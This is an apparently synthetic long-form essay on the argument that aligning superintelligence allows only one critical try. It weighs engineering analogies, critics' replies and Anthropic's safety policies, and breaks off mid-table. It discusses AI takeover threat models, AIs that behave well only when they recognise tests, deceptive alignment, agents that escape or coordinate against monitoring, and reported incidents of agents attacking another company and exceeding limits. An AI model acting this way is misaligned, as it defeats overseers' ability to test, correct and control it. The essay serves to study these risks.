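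People remember Chicago Pile-1 because it began the nuclear age and Castle Bravo because it harmed so many people. An ordinary power station that started without trouble is unlikely to appear in a list of examples. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 trials succeeded, a success rate of 90%. If people remember one success in 100 and one failure in five, the famous cases will include 9 successes and 20 failures, a success rate of 31%. If they instead remember one success in ten and one failure in 20, the success rate among the famous cases will be 95%.

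Eight countries are known to have tested nuclear weapons, and each produced a nuclear explosion on its first known test, although North Korea's in 2006 was much smaller than planned. This is a better record than new rocket builders have, but a country could have kept an earlier complete failure secret.

Survivorship bias is total for trials that could have killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record a failure. The fact that Trinity did not ignite the atmosphere is therefore weak evidence that the physicists had reasoned well. The measurements at Oak Ridge are much better evidence, because they could have shown that the physicists were wrong.

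## The argument that aligning superintelligence allows only one try

If the Trinity bomb had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to learn from the mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, would carry the same kind of risk. He argues that if developers fail to align such an AI, it will kill everyone, so they have to succeed on the first critical try.

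Yudkowsky made this case in June 2022, in a long numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. He wrote that most of the danger ultimately came from having to succeed on the first try. He thought people would find out which alignment ideas work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He argued that developers have neither, because if the leading company holds back, several others will be able to build something equally dangerous about two years later. He set a low standard for success, saying he would settle for a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

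Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the argument central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a review, Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, quotes their central claim that "ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap", meaning before AI is able to kill everyone. Adler notes that the book does not predict when superintelligence will arrive, how developers will build it or how it would defeat people. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their forecast to predicting that an ice cube will melt in a glass of water, which doesn't require tracking each molecule. They think people could eventually solve alignment, and they want superintelligence built once that happens.

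Yudkowsky wrote *Irretrievability* in 2026 mainly because he felt people kept misreading the phrase "only one try". The essay adds few new reasons to expect failure, but it explains what he means more clearly than his earlier work does.

### The premises and the cases behind them

The argument has five premises. Yudkowsky and Soares support most of them with examples from engineering or history.

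| Premise | Main examples |
|---|---|
| At some point AI will be able to defeat humanity | None from engineering |
| A failure after that point will be final | Viking 1, the fall of France in 1940 |
| All earlier tests use AI that cannot defeat humanity, so the conditions differ | Mars Observer, a mock dictator |
| Engineers with far better theories often fail across smaller gaps | Mars Observer, Chernobyl |
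| Nobody has such a theory for AI | Medieval alchemy |

The history of spaceflight cannot show that AI could defeat humanity, because no space probe ever threatened its builders. In 2022 Yudkowsky's usual example was an AI that persuades somebody to mix mail-order proteins, which then build microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. Nobody has built such machines, and he offered the story as a lower limit on what a very capable AI could do, not as a forecast. According to a review in Lawfare, the book does not settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed, how hard alignment is, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

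Viking 1 only partly supports the claim that failure would be final. Its controllers lost the lander by damaging the system they needed for repairs, and developers could lose control of an AI in a similar way if it stopped accepting corrections. But as Adler points out, the builders of a lost spacecraft can try again with a few more years of work and hundreds of millions of dollars.

Yudkowsky uses the fall of France in 1940 as an example of a failure that could not be retried. From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, an expensive chain of forts based on the lessons of the First World War. It left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because commanders expected an attack there to take at least three days, and more probably a week, giving them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes faster than that, and France surrendered six weeks later, with no chance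 to go back and extend the forts.

France did regain its independence in 1944, but only because other countries had kept fighting. If AI defeated humanity, there would be no outside ally to reverse the result, so in this respect the example understates Yudkowsky's point.

He also uses the war to answer people who say that developers will get many tries because most AI errors are harmless. An army can lose a soldier, or a whole battle, without losing the war. A shoe company's founders can redesign a shoe many times, but they usually get only one try at making the company succeed before the money runs out. Surviving many small mistakes therefore doesn't show that a project can survive a large one.

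### Why tests on weaker AI might mislead

The main spaceflight example of tests differing from real conditions is Mars Observer, whose eleven months of weightlessness NASA could not reproduce on Earth. Tests of an AI would differ from real use in another way, because the AI can reason about its situation. Unlike a valve, which works the same whether or not anyone is watching, an AI might behave well only because it has worked out that it could not yet get away with behaving badly.

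Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*. Suppose people want to know whether Bob could safely be dictator of their country, so they make him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour there reveals little about what he would do with an army. *Irretrievability* similarly argues that lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion.

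Developers might get around this by tricking a weaker AI into believing it has a chance to take over, then training it not to take that chance. Proponents of the one-try argument reply that this works only on an AI that is easy enough to fool. An AI that reads about a weapon in a test is also in a different position from one that has designed a real weapon and understands it in detail. Developers could also study what happens inside the AI to predict what it would do with a real opportunity. The prediction would depend on a theory of how AI systems think and how that thinking changes as they become more capable. Nobody could fully test the theory without giving a powerful AI a real opportunity to take over.

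Some problems may not appear in weaker systems at all. In 2022 Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that deceives its developers by pretending to be aligned. If this deception emerges after about half of the other problems have appeared, the remaining half will first appear in systems that may already be hiding their intentions. He had no data on the order in which problems emerge, so "half" is only an illustration.

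### Why better theory might not be enough

Yudkowsky points out that NASA lost Mars Observer even though its engineers had learned from earlier probes and tested the hardware in conditions resembling space. They also knew the relevant laws of physics almost exactly, had good models of how the equipment behaved, and spent years thinking about what could go wrong. He thinks the mission would have failed much sooner without this knowledge, but argues that a project can come close to working and still fail completely. The Soviet reactor design used at Chernobyl, for example, had run for many years before one of the reactors exploded.

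Yudkowsky and Soares also apply this to scientific theories. Newton's laws of motion predicted almost everything that physicists could measure for two centuries. But engineers who relied on them to send a cargo to another star at close to the speed of light would have failed, because the laws break down at such speeds. The warnings were small, such as a slight mismatch between Mercury's predicted and observed orbit. A regulator who refused to allow the launch because of Mercury would have been right but would have looked absurd.

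These examples were chosen because they went wrong, so they show that failure is possible despite good theory, but not how often it happens. NASA has succeeded in nine of ten attempts to land on Mars. Some of the failures had less to do with unfamiliar conditions than the argument suggests. Mars Polar Lander was probably lost to a software fault that repeating a test on Earth could have exposed, though Adler suggests its builders may not have foreseen what it would encounter on Mars.

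To support the claim that AI lacks a comparable theory, Yudkowsky compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but could not reliably predict which new ones would. He accepts that nineteenth-century metallurgists, who improved their alloys without understanding the crystals inside, would be a politer comparison. Adler contrasts AI with nuclear physics, where scientists know exactly when a chain reaction will start to grow, whereas nobody can calculate the point at which an AI would become able to kill everyone.

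However, people can solve some problems without a full theory. Rocketdyne fixed the F-1 engine's instability largely by trial and error, although it could destroy engines in testing and try again. The researchers Paul Christiano and Sam Marks think developers could learn more from experiments on weaker AI than Yudkowsky thinks.

### What Yudkowsky says he does not claim

Yudkowsky thinks developers can learn something beforehand, but doubts that they will learn enough. In his 2022 list, he wrote that they could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. Critics had some excuse for thinking he was making a stronger claim, because he spent much of the list explaining why this information would not help. In the discussion below *Irretrievability*, one commenter compared the list with a critic's summary, according to which Yudkowsky said that nothing could be learned from earlier experiments,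 and judged the summary a mild exaggeration.

He also does not claim that AI would have to take over instantly. The German army crossed the border one unit after another, and Mars Observer spent 330 days in space before it was lost. A gradual process can still move too fast for people to understand what is going wrong and rebuild their defences. The speed of AI progress matters because people are more likely to notice and correct a problem that develops over ten years than one that develops over ten days.

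Yudkowsky says he never argued that developers should make AI safe by pure theory or mathematical proof, and he blames this misunderstanding on mathematical papers that his institute published around 2015. A proof about how a system behaves in one set of conditions would not guarantee its behaviour in another. But Yudkowsky and Soares do think that engineers who succeed on a first try usually have strong predictive theories. They think developers need both experiments and a theory good enough to carry the results over to more powerful AI.

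### Projects that good engineers turn down

Yudkowsky thinks that engineers in dangerous fields succeed mainly because they recognise which projects they can do. His example is a nuclear engineer asked to build a reactor that uses only plain water to absorb neutrons. The engineer would refuse, because water also slows neutrons down, nobody can add or remove it as quickly as a control rod, and it turns to steam as the reactor heats up.

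He then imagines asking an aerospace engineer to use NASA's methods to create a contagious virus that stops people from ageing. The engineer would refuse this too, because nobody knows what such a virus would look like. NASA's checks and reviews are meant to make sure that a design works once engineers understand why it should, and they cannot supply that understanding. Yudkowsky argues that scientists know far more about ageing than about what happens inside modern AI, so careful procedures alone would help even less with superintelligence.

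Aerospace success rates cover only the projects that engineers agreed to try. The rates would presumably be lower if they included the projects engineers rejected as hopeless.

Apollo fits the argument less well, because the American government committed to a Moon landing before anyone knew how to make the F-1 engine stable. So good engineers sometimes accept projects they don't yet know how to finish. But von Braun's engineers had a fairly clear idea of what a working Moon rocket would look like, and they could keep testing until the engine was stable.

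### One try does not mean a likely failure

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith separates the number of tries from the chance of failure. If a bottle of water turns out to contain a deadly poison, someone who drinks from it cannot learn from the mistake. In that sense every first sip is a critical try, but nobody worries about it, because poison is very unlikely. The same would be true of a small experiment near a supervolcano if there were a remote chance of it setting off an eruption that killed everyone.

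If AI could defeat humanity and nobody could undo the result, the stakes would be enormous, but the likelihood of failure would still depend on how hard alignment is and how much developers can learn beforehand. Adler is not certain that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, but he argues that even a 1–2% chance of killing everyone would be far too high to tolerate. On that view, people could accept much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case for caution without sharing their confidence that the attempt to align superintelligence would fail.

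### Who could defeat humanity

Carlsmith then asks whether a first critical try has to happen at all. He ties that try to the moment when AI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. Until then, people are safe from such a takeover because AI lacks the power to carry it out, but afterwards their safety depends on AI not choosing to do so.

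He distinguishes four ways in which AI agents, systems that act on their own in pursuit of goals, could have such an advantage.

| Type of advantage | What a disaster would require | How hard it is to prevent AI from gaining it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries to take over | Possible if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
| Coordination | Several agents try together | Harder, because people may rely on some agents to restrain others |
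| Short-term correlation | Several agents seek power separately within a short time | Harder still, because blocking contact between them isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Several agents seek power separately over a long time | Easier than the short-term case, because people have more time to respond |

Many stories about AI disaster involve a single agent taking over. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent any one agent from gaining that much power, and that they should try. They would need to keep power widely distributed and defences strong enough to stop one rogue system. This would be difficult if an AI could quickly copy and improve itself, or if one started far ahead of the others.

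The obvious way to restrain a superhuman AI is to use other superhuman AIs. A company might need one to stop a skilled AI hacker and another to supervise an assistant whose work no person can follow. A country might need several in its armed forces. Deploying all these AIs could prevent any single one from gaining the power to defeat humanity, but it could also give them that power as a group.

Carlsmith thinks people could reduce this risk by relying partly on software that does not act on its own, tools whose properties they can check, and technologies that favour the defender. They could also deny AI agents private channels for making plans. He expects this to be difficult with highly superintelligent agents, and thinks some group of them will probably gain a coordination advantage eventually if development continues unabated.

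Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the idea of AIs policing each other by saying that any such arrangement would itself have to work the first time people relied on it. That is correct, but an arrangement that fails only if several agents all fail could still be safer than dependence on one. Adler says he is torn, because he feels such a scheme should add some protection but would not want to bet on it at such high stakes.

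### Failures that happen together

AI agents could also disempower people without cooperating with each other. In Carlsmith's example, one agent escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto computers in one country, and later another does the same elsewhere. The two may not know about each other and could even be rivals. If this happens often enough and cannot be contained, people could gradually lose control.

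The danger depends on how likely the agents are to act at around the same time. Suppose a disaster requires three agents to seek power in the same week, and each has a 1% chance of doing so. If their choices are independent, the chance that all three do it is one in a million. If they are copies of one model with the same flaw, the chance could be close to 1%. A shared flaw like this stopped both of Ariane 5's guidance units.

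Carlsmith describes other things that could make several agents act at once. A war or natural disaster might weaken people's defences and improve many agents' chances of success. One agent's attempt could also prompt others to join in, because they want a share of the gains or expect tighter controls if the attempt fails. Agents that had never communicated could then end up working together.

If the same events unfolded over months or years, people would have more time to deal with one escape before the next. A single failure would then not be catastrophic or final, and people could learn from it. There could still be a first critical try, but Carlsmith's analysis shows that people's choices can affect when it occurs and how many systems would have to fail.

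### Whether anyone would notice the critical try

Unlike a rocket's first launch, the first critical try with AI might not have a clear date. Carlsmith notes that people won't necessarily know when an AI has gained a decisive advantage. In the discussion below *Irretrievability*, another commenter points out that if people hand over AI safety work to AI, several moments could qualify as the first critical try: the handover itself, the first time that AIs could win if they all conspired, and the point when those AIs eventually build a superintelligence.

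The first critical try might not be the last, because developers might later build a more powerful AI that could also take over. If each of ten successive systems had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 18%. Success with one system might provide evidence about the next, but each new system could also differ in ways that matter.

Carlsmith thinks people might catch an AI attempting a takeover before it is strong enough to succeed, and learn from the attempt. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, from the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI may never do anything clearly alarming while it is too weak to be dangerous. Each escape attempt might be only slightly more competent than the last, so people would get used to them. In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*,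 from the same companion, they add that a warning doesn't help much if people don't know how to fix the problem. Developers could still respond by stopping, as Fermi's team could have done at any layer of the pile, but with AI, every company capable of building the next system would have to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty to restrict research on superintelligence before anyone reaches that point.

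## How far lessons from weaker AI systems carry over

Many of Yudkowsky's critics accept that alignment may have to work the first time it really counts, but disagree with him about how much developers can learn before then. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky's 2022 list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He wrote that Yudkowsky often shifts between claiming that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try and claiming that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second.

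Christiano thinks ordinary research methods will work on much of the alignment problem. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures and measure how far they are from understanding what happens inside an AI, which is the goal of interpretability research. He also doubts that alignment has to survive one large jump in ability. Developers can keep training an AI as it gradually becomes more capable, and he sees nothing in foreseeable methods that would require them to align a weak system and then hope the result holds for a far stronger one.

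Gradual training answers only part of Yudkowsky's argument. An AI that has just become able to defeat humanity may be only slightly more capable than its predecessor, but it faces a different choice, because betrayal would now succeed. But this threshold may not be sharp. An AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected stronger rivals to appear soon, and developers could learn from a failed attempt.

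Christiano also disputes Yudkowsky's claim that an AI's deception would hide other problems until it was too late. He argues that researchers can study deception in advance. Once they solve it, they can study the other problems, which hardly matter if deception remains unsolved. This is a good reply if they solve deception early enough to leave time for the other problems.

Christiano is seriously worried that a sufficiently capable AI could behave well in training with a very wide range of motives, since good behaviour would protect its influence. He also expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. NASA could not send people to the Moon until Rocketdyne had stopped the F-1 engine from destroying itself, but an AI company may be able to keep selling its products without fixing a deeper fault. Christiano concludes that this makes the problem vastly harder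 for institutions, though not much harder scientifically.

Chernobyl may have been such an institutional failure. According to one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had described in classified reports how the reactor could explode under the conditions in which it later did. The authorities considered the repair too expensive and relied on a rule meant to keep operators away from those conditions, but the control room did not display the number operators needed to follow it. If this account is right, the designers knew enough to prevent the accident but did not act on that knowledge.

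### Learning something and learning enough

The argument resumed in 2026 in the discussion below *Irretrievability*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, collected statements by Christiano, Sam Marks, Joe Carlsmith and Buck Shlegeris and said they all misrepresented Yudkowsky's central point, though he was less sure about Carlsmith, whose essays he had not reread. He thought critics should first agree that alignment is a "first critical try" problem and that this matters, and then explain why they are more optimistic.

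Another commenter defended Yudkowsky with an analogy. If Alice asks whether she will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, telling her that selling paintings brings in money does not help. Yudkowsky is likewise asking whether developers will learn enough, and critics who reply that developers will learn something have not answered his question.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use untrusted AI safely, agreed that the question is how much carries over from weaker AI to stronger AI. But he pointed out that this is also a problem for *Irretrievability*, which contains no argument that could show how much does. He is right, because the essay's examples show only that good engineers can fail.

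In the same discussion, Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, restated his view that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an unrecoverable catastrophe. He thinks work on weaker AI can lower that probability substantially. The size of the reduction depends on how long developers have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the next ones. In his view, the process ends either in catastrophe or when people hand over to AIs that can manage the situation from then on.

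If the chance of catastrophe at level i is pᵢ, the chance of surviving n levels is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Engineers use the same formula for a chain of steps that must all work. Each pᵢ is estimated on the assumption that the earlier levels went well. With five levels and a 10% risk at each, the total risk is 41%. If preparation halves the risk at every level, the total falls to 23%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why Marks considers a forecast poor if it leaves out preparation. Preparation can also help a great deal and still leave a risk that most people would find unacceptable.

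Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, uses similar reasoning to reach a gloomier conclusion. If the only problem were the usual optimism of people working on a project, he would guess about a two-thirds chance of success on a single critical try. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance that at least one fails is 56%. He expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next, and an aligned one could still produce a successor that is not. After adding secrecy, poor understanding and competition between companies, he puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if the companies carry on with their current plans. His overall estimate of the chance of failure is lower because governments might agree on rules that slow the companies down.

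### How similar is similar enough

Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, accepts that AI able to kill everyone would operate in different conditions from AI that developers can test safely. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, he argued that the conditions might still be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

The example supports both sides. Most machines still work after the move, but an appliance made only for America's 120 volts may burn out on Australia's 230. A voltage mismatch also led to the explosion on Apollo 13. Someone who knows which differences matter can check for them, but nobody has a complete list of the ones that matter for AI.

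According to one commenter, the two disagree because Yudkowsky thinks a single important difference between weaker and stronger AI systems would probably be fatal, while Shlegeris seems to think either that it would take more than one or that each difference is less likely to matter. Another commenter argued that the record of forecasting suggests few events are so unusual that similar cases teach nothing. On that view, anyone who predicts a sudden break with all earlier systems needs a specific argument for it. Yudkowsky would say his argument is that earlier systems could not win a conflict with humanity and later ones could.

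Shlegeris does not dismiss the danger. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he called the first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience. But the book's thesis did not persuade him, because he thought the book failed to address crucial counterarguments. He has some sympathy for a narrower version of the title, that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, but objects that the book often drops this condition.

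The condition matters because techniques could change a lot before superintelligence arrives. Developers will have time to study AIs about as able as human experts and put them to work if those AIs exist for several years before superintelligence, but will have much less chance to do either if the gap is only a few months. Christiano expected AI to go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it in years rather than decades, and thought there was a real chance that this would take only months.

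### How AI differs from a rocket

AI developers have some advantages over rocket engineers, but they also face a difficulty that no rocket presents.

| | Rocket or space probe | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a test | Slow and expensive, and may destroy the vehicle | Developers can run copies millions of times |
| Looking inside | Engineers know what each part is for | Developers can read every number in the model but understand little of what the numbers do |
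| Help from the system itself | None | It may be able to do safety research |
| Recognising a test | Impossible | Possible |
| Changes from one version to the next | Engineers can often test a change separately | Developers often combine many changes in one new model |

Repeated testing can give AI developers evidence of reliability that rocket builders have long lacked, because nobody can launch a new rocket a million times before its first real mission. If an AI passed a million independent tests without a failure, developers could be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions was below about three in a million.

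This calculation is not valid if the AI behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an AI misbehaves whenever it thinks it is not being tested, and it mistakes one test in every 1,000 for real use. Developers would have about a 95% chance of catching it within 3,000 tests. If it recognised every test, even a million tests would not catch it. The tests also have to differ, because an AI that recognises a scenario once will probably recognise it every time.

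Kokotajlo considers this a huge difference between alignment and almost every other kind of engineering. A dummy with an astronaut's mass can replace the astronaut in a test flight because the capsule behaves the same with either. He asks readers to imagine a capsule whose software contains a setting that is on in every test and off only when people are aboard. The setting affects many other parts of the software, and the engineers cannot read the code.

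An AI's goals could also change without it planning to deceive anyone. Kokotajlo suggests that once thousands of copies are doing research together, they will come across arguments and make discoveries that never came up in testing, and that some of these could change what they want. He compares this to testing a car for a day in a workshop and then driving it for ten years through Texan dust and Canadian snow.

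In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith also singles out the possibility that an AI would work against its testers, which could keep developers from learning enough about its motives while the stakes are low. He leaves the question open.

### Using AI to align AI

Much of the optimists' case depends on AI becoming useful for safety research before it becomes dangerous. Christiano expects AI to generate ideas, find problems in them and suggest improvements well before it can double the speed of AI research. He thinks that by the time it can do that, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He adds that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so people could benefit from research they could not have done themselves.

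The engineering record offers some support for this, though checking is not always easy. Engineers found the unit error within six days of losing Mars Climate Orbiter, but they had missed it for the previous nine months. People checking an AI's alignment research would have to catch mistakes, including any the AI had inserted deliberately, before they caused a failure.

Other researchers think that an AI able to make real progress on alignment would already be capable enough to be catastrophically dangerous. Greenblatt places most of his hope in handing safety work over to AIs, and thinks the main problem is making sure they do it well. This requires less than solving alignment permanently, because the AIs would only need to pursue the intended aims reliably while they worked on the next generation.

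Estimates of the benefit are mostly guesses. One participant in a related discussion thought that a huge amount of ordinary machine-learning research, done very well at the right time, might lower the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. Because the estimate assumes so much good work, it describes what developers could achieve rather than what they are likely to do.

### Warnings that lead only to patches

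One alignment researcher found it hard to believe that AIs would seem perfectly helpful until the day they took over. He expected people to see many increasingly large failures as AIs moved from short tasks to running teams and organisations. To avoid detection, the AIs would have to conceal their intentions every time, even while they still failed at other tasks. If disaster came anyway, he wrote, people would have "had many shots and missed them all".

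A critic replied that companies do notice failures but tend to patch them. In his account, a company invests too little in a problem until it hurts the product. By then the company cannot afford to stop using the model, so it adopts a technique that makes the failure rarer without removing the cause. The remaining failures are harder to detect, and the company moves on to a more capable model. A falling failure rate would then look like progress even if the underlying fault remained.

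Another participant pointed out that even a monitoring system improved after many failures would not face its real test until AI could actually take over, when one missed case could be enough for it to do so. A third asked companies to show that they could nearly eliminate current failures, such as lying and deleting people's code, before building anything stronger. This is reasonable, since methods that do not work on today's models are unlikely to work on harder cases. But meeting this request would not show that the methods would work on an AI with a real chance of taking over.

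Interpretability might reveal an AI's plan before the AI carries it out. A commenter below *Irretrievability* wrote that this could turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. Someone replied that the company would then carry on, because its competitors were catching up, and face the same danger again. According to Kokotajlo, simulated AIs in several of the AI Futures Project's war games told their company's chief executive that they could not reliably align the next model and needed more time. The people playing the executives overruled them. A war game shows what its players find plausible, and real executives might decide differently.

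Kokotajlo also describes ways to make a critical try less dangerous. Developers can make it less of a first try by testing in conditions very close to real use and keeping the AI from recognising the tests. They can make it less critical by adding layers of monitoring and backup, or by giving AIs an incentive to cooperate, so that a single failure would not be final. Rocket engineers have long used realistic ground tests, spare parts and escape systems for similar purposes.

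### Tests and incidents in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. The true rate may have been higher, because the figure covers only awareness that researchers could detect. The rise supports the pessimists, because it suggests that tests can become less informative as training continues. Optimists can reply that researchers measured the change in a model that was not dangerous, which is the kind of early lesson they expect.

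There is also early evidence that AI can help with alignment. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures. The result fits Christiano's prediction that AI would contribute to safety research before it became catastrophically dangerous. It is weaker evidence that AI can help with failures nobody has identified, and the mitigations may have made the ten failures rarer without removing their causes.

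During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident the following month. Marks's side can point out that the failure was survivable and that developers could study it. For Yudkowsky's side, the incident shows that a company can be wrong about whether its test is contained, and experiments on weaker AI are supposed to be safe because they are contained.

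Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had later shelved the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. OpenAI did this despite strong competition, which counts against the prediction that companies will always patch a fault and carry on. But the testers could see this model misbehave, and a model that recognised the tests and behaved well during them would have passed.

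A safety case can make such judgements more open. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Whoever writes it has to explain why the tests should predict what the system will do in service, and outsiders can then challenge that reasoning. For example, they might have questioned the assumptions behind Ariane 5's reused software, which nobody seems to have checked against flight data. Anyone writing a safety case for a very capable AI would need to explain why it would behave the same way once it could succeed in taking over, and no test on a weaker system can establish that directly.

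## What launch and landing rates can say about AI

First-attempt success rates in engineering could provide a starting estimate for a first critical try with AI, but the estimate depends mostly on which record one chooses.

| Reference class | Successes | Success rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Moon landings by newcomers, 2019–2025 | 1 of 7 | 14% | 2–50% |
| First flights of new rockets since 2010 | 29 of 51 | 57% | 43–70% |
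| First crewed flights of new spacecraft | 10 of 11 | 91% | 65–99% |

A new result within a class changes these rates much less than switching classes does. Another clean landing by a newcomer would raise the Moon lander rate from 14% to 25%, and another lost crew would lower the crewed spacecraft rate from 91% to 83%. Switching from Moon landers to crewed spacecraft raises the estimate by 77 percentage points.

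Each class has strengths and weaknesses as a comparison for aligning superintelligence. The builders of the Moon landers were newcomers, as AI companies are to aligning superintelligence, but they were attempting something that others had already done. The crewed flights put lives at risk, but engineers had usually flown the spacecraft without people first. The rockets are the largest sample, but most carried only things their owners could replace. No class includes a failure that would have killed everyone on Earth, or a machine that could hide its faults.

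### Failure rates are partly a choice

Builders can usually lower the risk of a first attempt by paying for more tests. A builder who only wants to limit costs will stop testing when the next test costs more than the expected loss it would prevent.

The same engineers could build two rockets with very different failure rates if one rocket's failure would cost far more than the other's. Suppose a rocket has a 50% chance of failing, and each $5 million test halves the remaining risk. If a failure would cost $15 million, the first test would save only $3.75 million on average, so the builder skips it and flies with the 50% risk. If a failure would kill a crew and cost $5 billion, eight tests are worth their price, and they cut the risk to about 1 in 500.

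Each kind of test reveals only some faults, so real tests do not keep halving the risk. But success rates also depend on how much safety developers pay for. NASA accepted that about half of its cheap commercial Moon landings would fail, while it spent years practising how the Webb telescope would unfold. Anyone who applies one of these rates to AI is therefore also assuming that AI developers will pay for a similar amount of safety.

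If a failure could kill everyone, this reasoning would justify far more testing than any crewed spacecraft has had. However, a company would bear only a small part of that loss, and it may fear that a rival will go first. Suppose it thinks its next system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which six more months of work would cut to 5%. It also thinks that if it waits, there is an 80% chance that a careless rival will go first with a system that has a 20% chance of causing one. If only the first system counts, waiting carries a total risk of 17%, compared with 10% for going ahead now, so the company goes ahead. Its logic is sound if its estimates are right, but every company can reason this way, and each may think the others are careless.

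### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its safety policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic expected to fall behind less responsible developers if it slowed down alone. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the new version says the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one at least as capable.

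GovAI notes that Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any standard that a builder enforces on itself has this weakness. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended the change as the right way to reduce AI risk and said that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

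Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that if safety requires the industry-wide measures, a company that does less is not doing enough by its own account. He is right about what safety would require, but Anthropic can reply that no single company can provide it.

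On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed training its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular danger had prompted the delay and that the measures were costly. He also called for mandatory testing by governments or outside organisations, which would put cautious companies at less of a disadvantage because their rivals would face the same tests.

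*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news. This suggests that investors did not mind the delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence. Six weeks is a short delay by the standards of crewed spaceflight, since NASA waited more than three years between Artemis I and Artemis II.

Outsiders cannot easily tell what level of risk Anthropic accepts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its main claims in words rather than numbers. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and says the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the risk from this source is at most 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 5% instead, the risk is at most 2%.

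Anthropic's record suggests that an AI company under competition will make some sacrifices for safety but will not promise to meet the standard for crewed flight even if its rivals do not. Many people consider Anthropic one of the more cautious AI companies, so the others may well promise less.

### Several critical steps

The rates above are for single attempts, but with AI there may be several critical attempts. If five attempts are independent and each has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 59%. For that chance to reach 95%, each attempt must have about a 99% chance of success.

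| Number of critical steps | Overall success at 90% per step | Success needed per step for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 81% | 97.5% |
| 5 | 59% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 12% | 99.7% |

Five steps would all succeed 62% of the time if each had the crewed success rate of 91%, and 6% of the time if each had the rate for new rockets.

The steps would probably not be independent. If the only danger is that developers' methods are unsound, and unsound methods always fail at the first step, the chance of success is 90% no matter how many steps follow. If half of the 10% risk comes from such a shared flaw and the rest is independent, the chance of succeeding at all five steps is about 72%.

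The risk could also change from step to step. If it starts at 10% and halves each time, as developers learn, the chance that every step succeeds is 82%. If it starts at 2% and doubles each time, as the systems become harder to understand, that chance is 49%. A new rocket design's failure rate falls quickly after its first flight, but a more capable AI is closer to another new design from an experienced builder, and 27% of such rockets still fail on their first flight.

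### Two sets of adjustments

People who disagree about AI could accept the same starting rate and adjust it differently. One simple method uses odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The 29 successes and 22 failures of new rockets give odds of about 1.3 to 1. For each consideration, they then multiply the odds by a factor, which is below 1 if the consideration makes success less likely.

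The factors below are invented to show how the method works.

| Difference between AI and a new rocket | Pessimist's factor | Optimist's factor |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker theory of how the system works | 1/4 | 1/2 |
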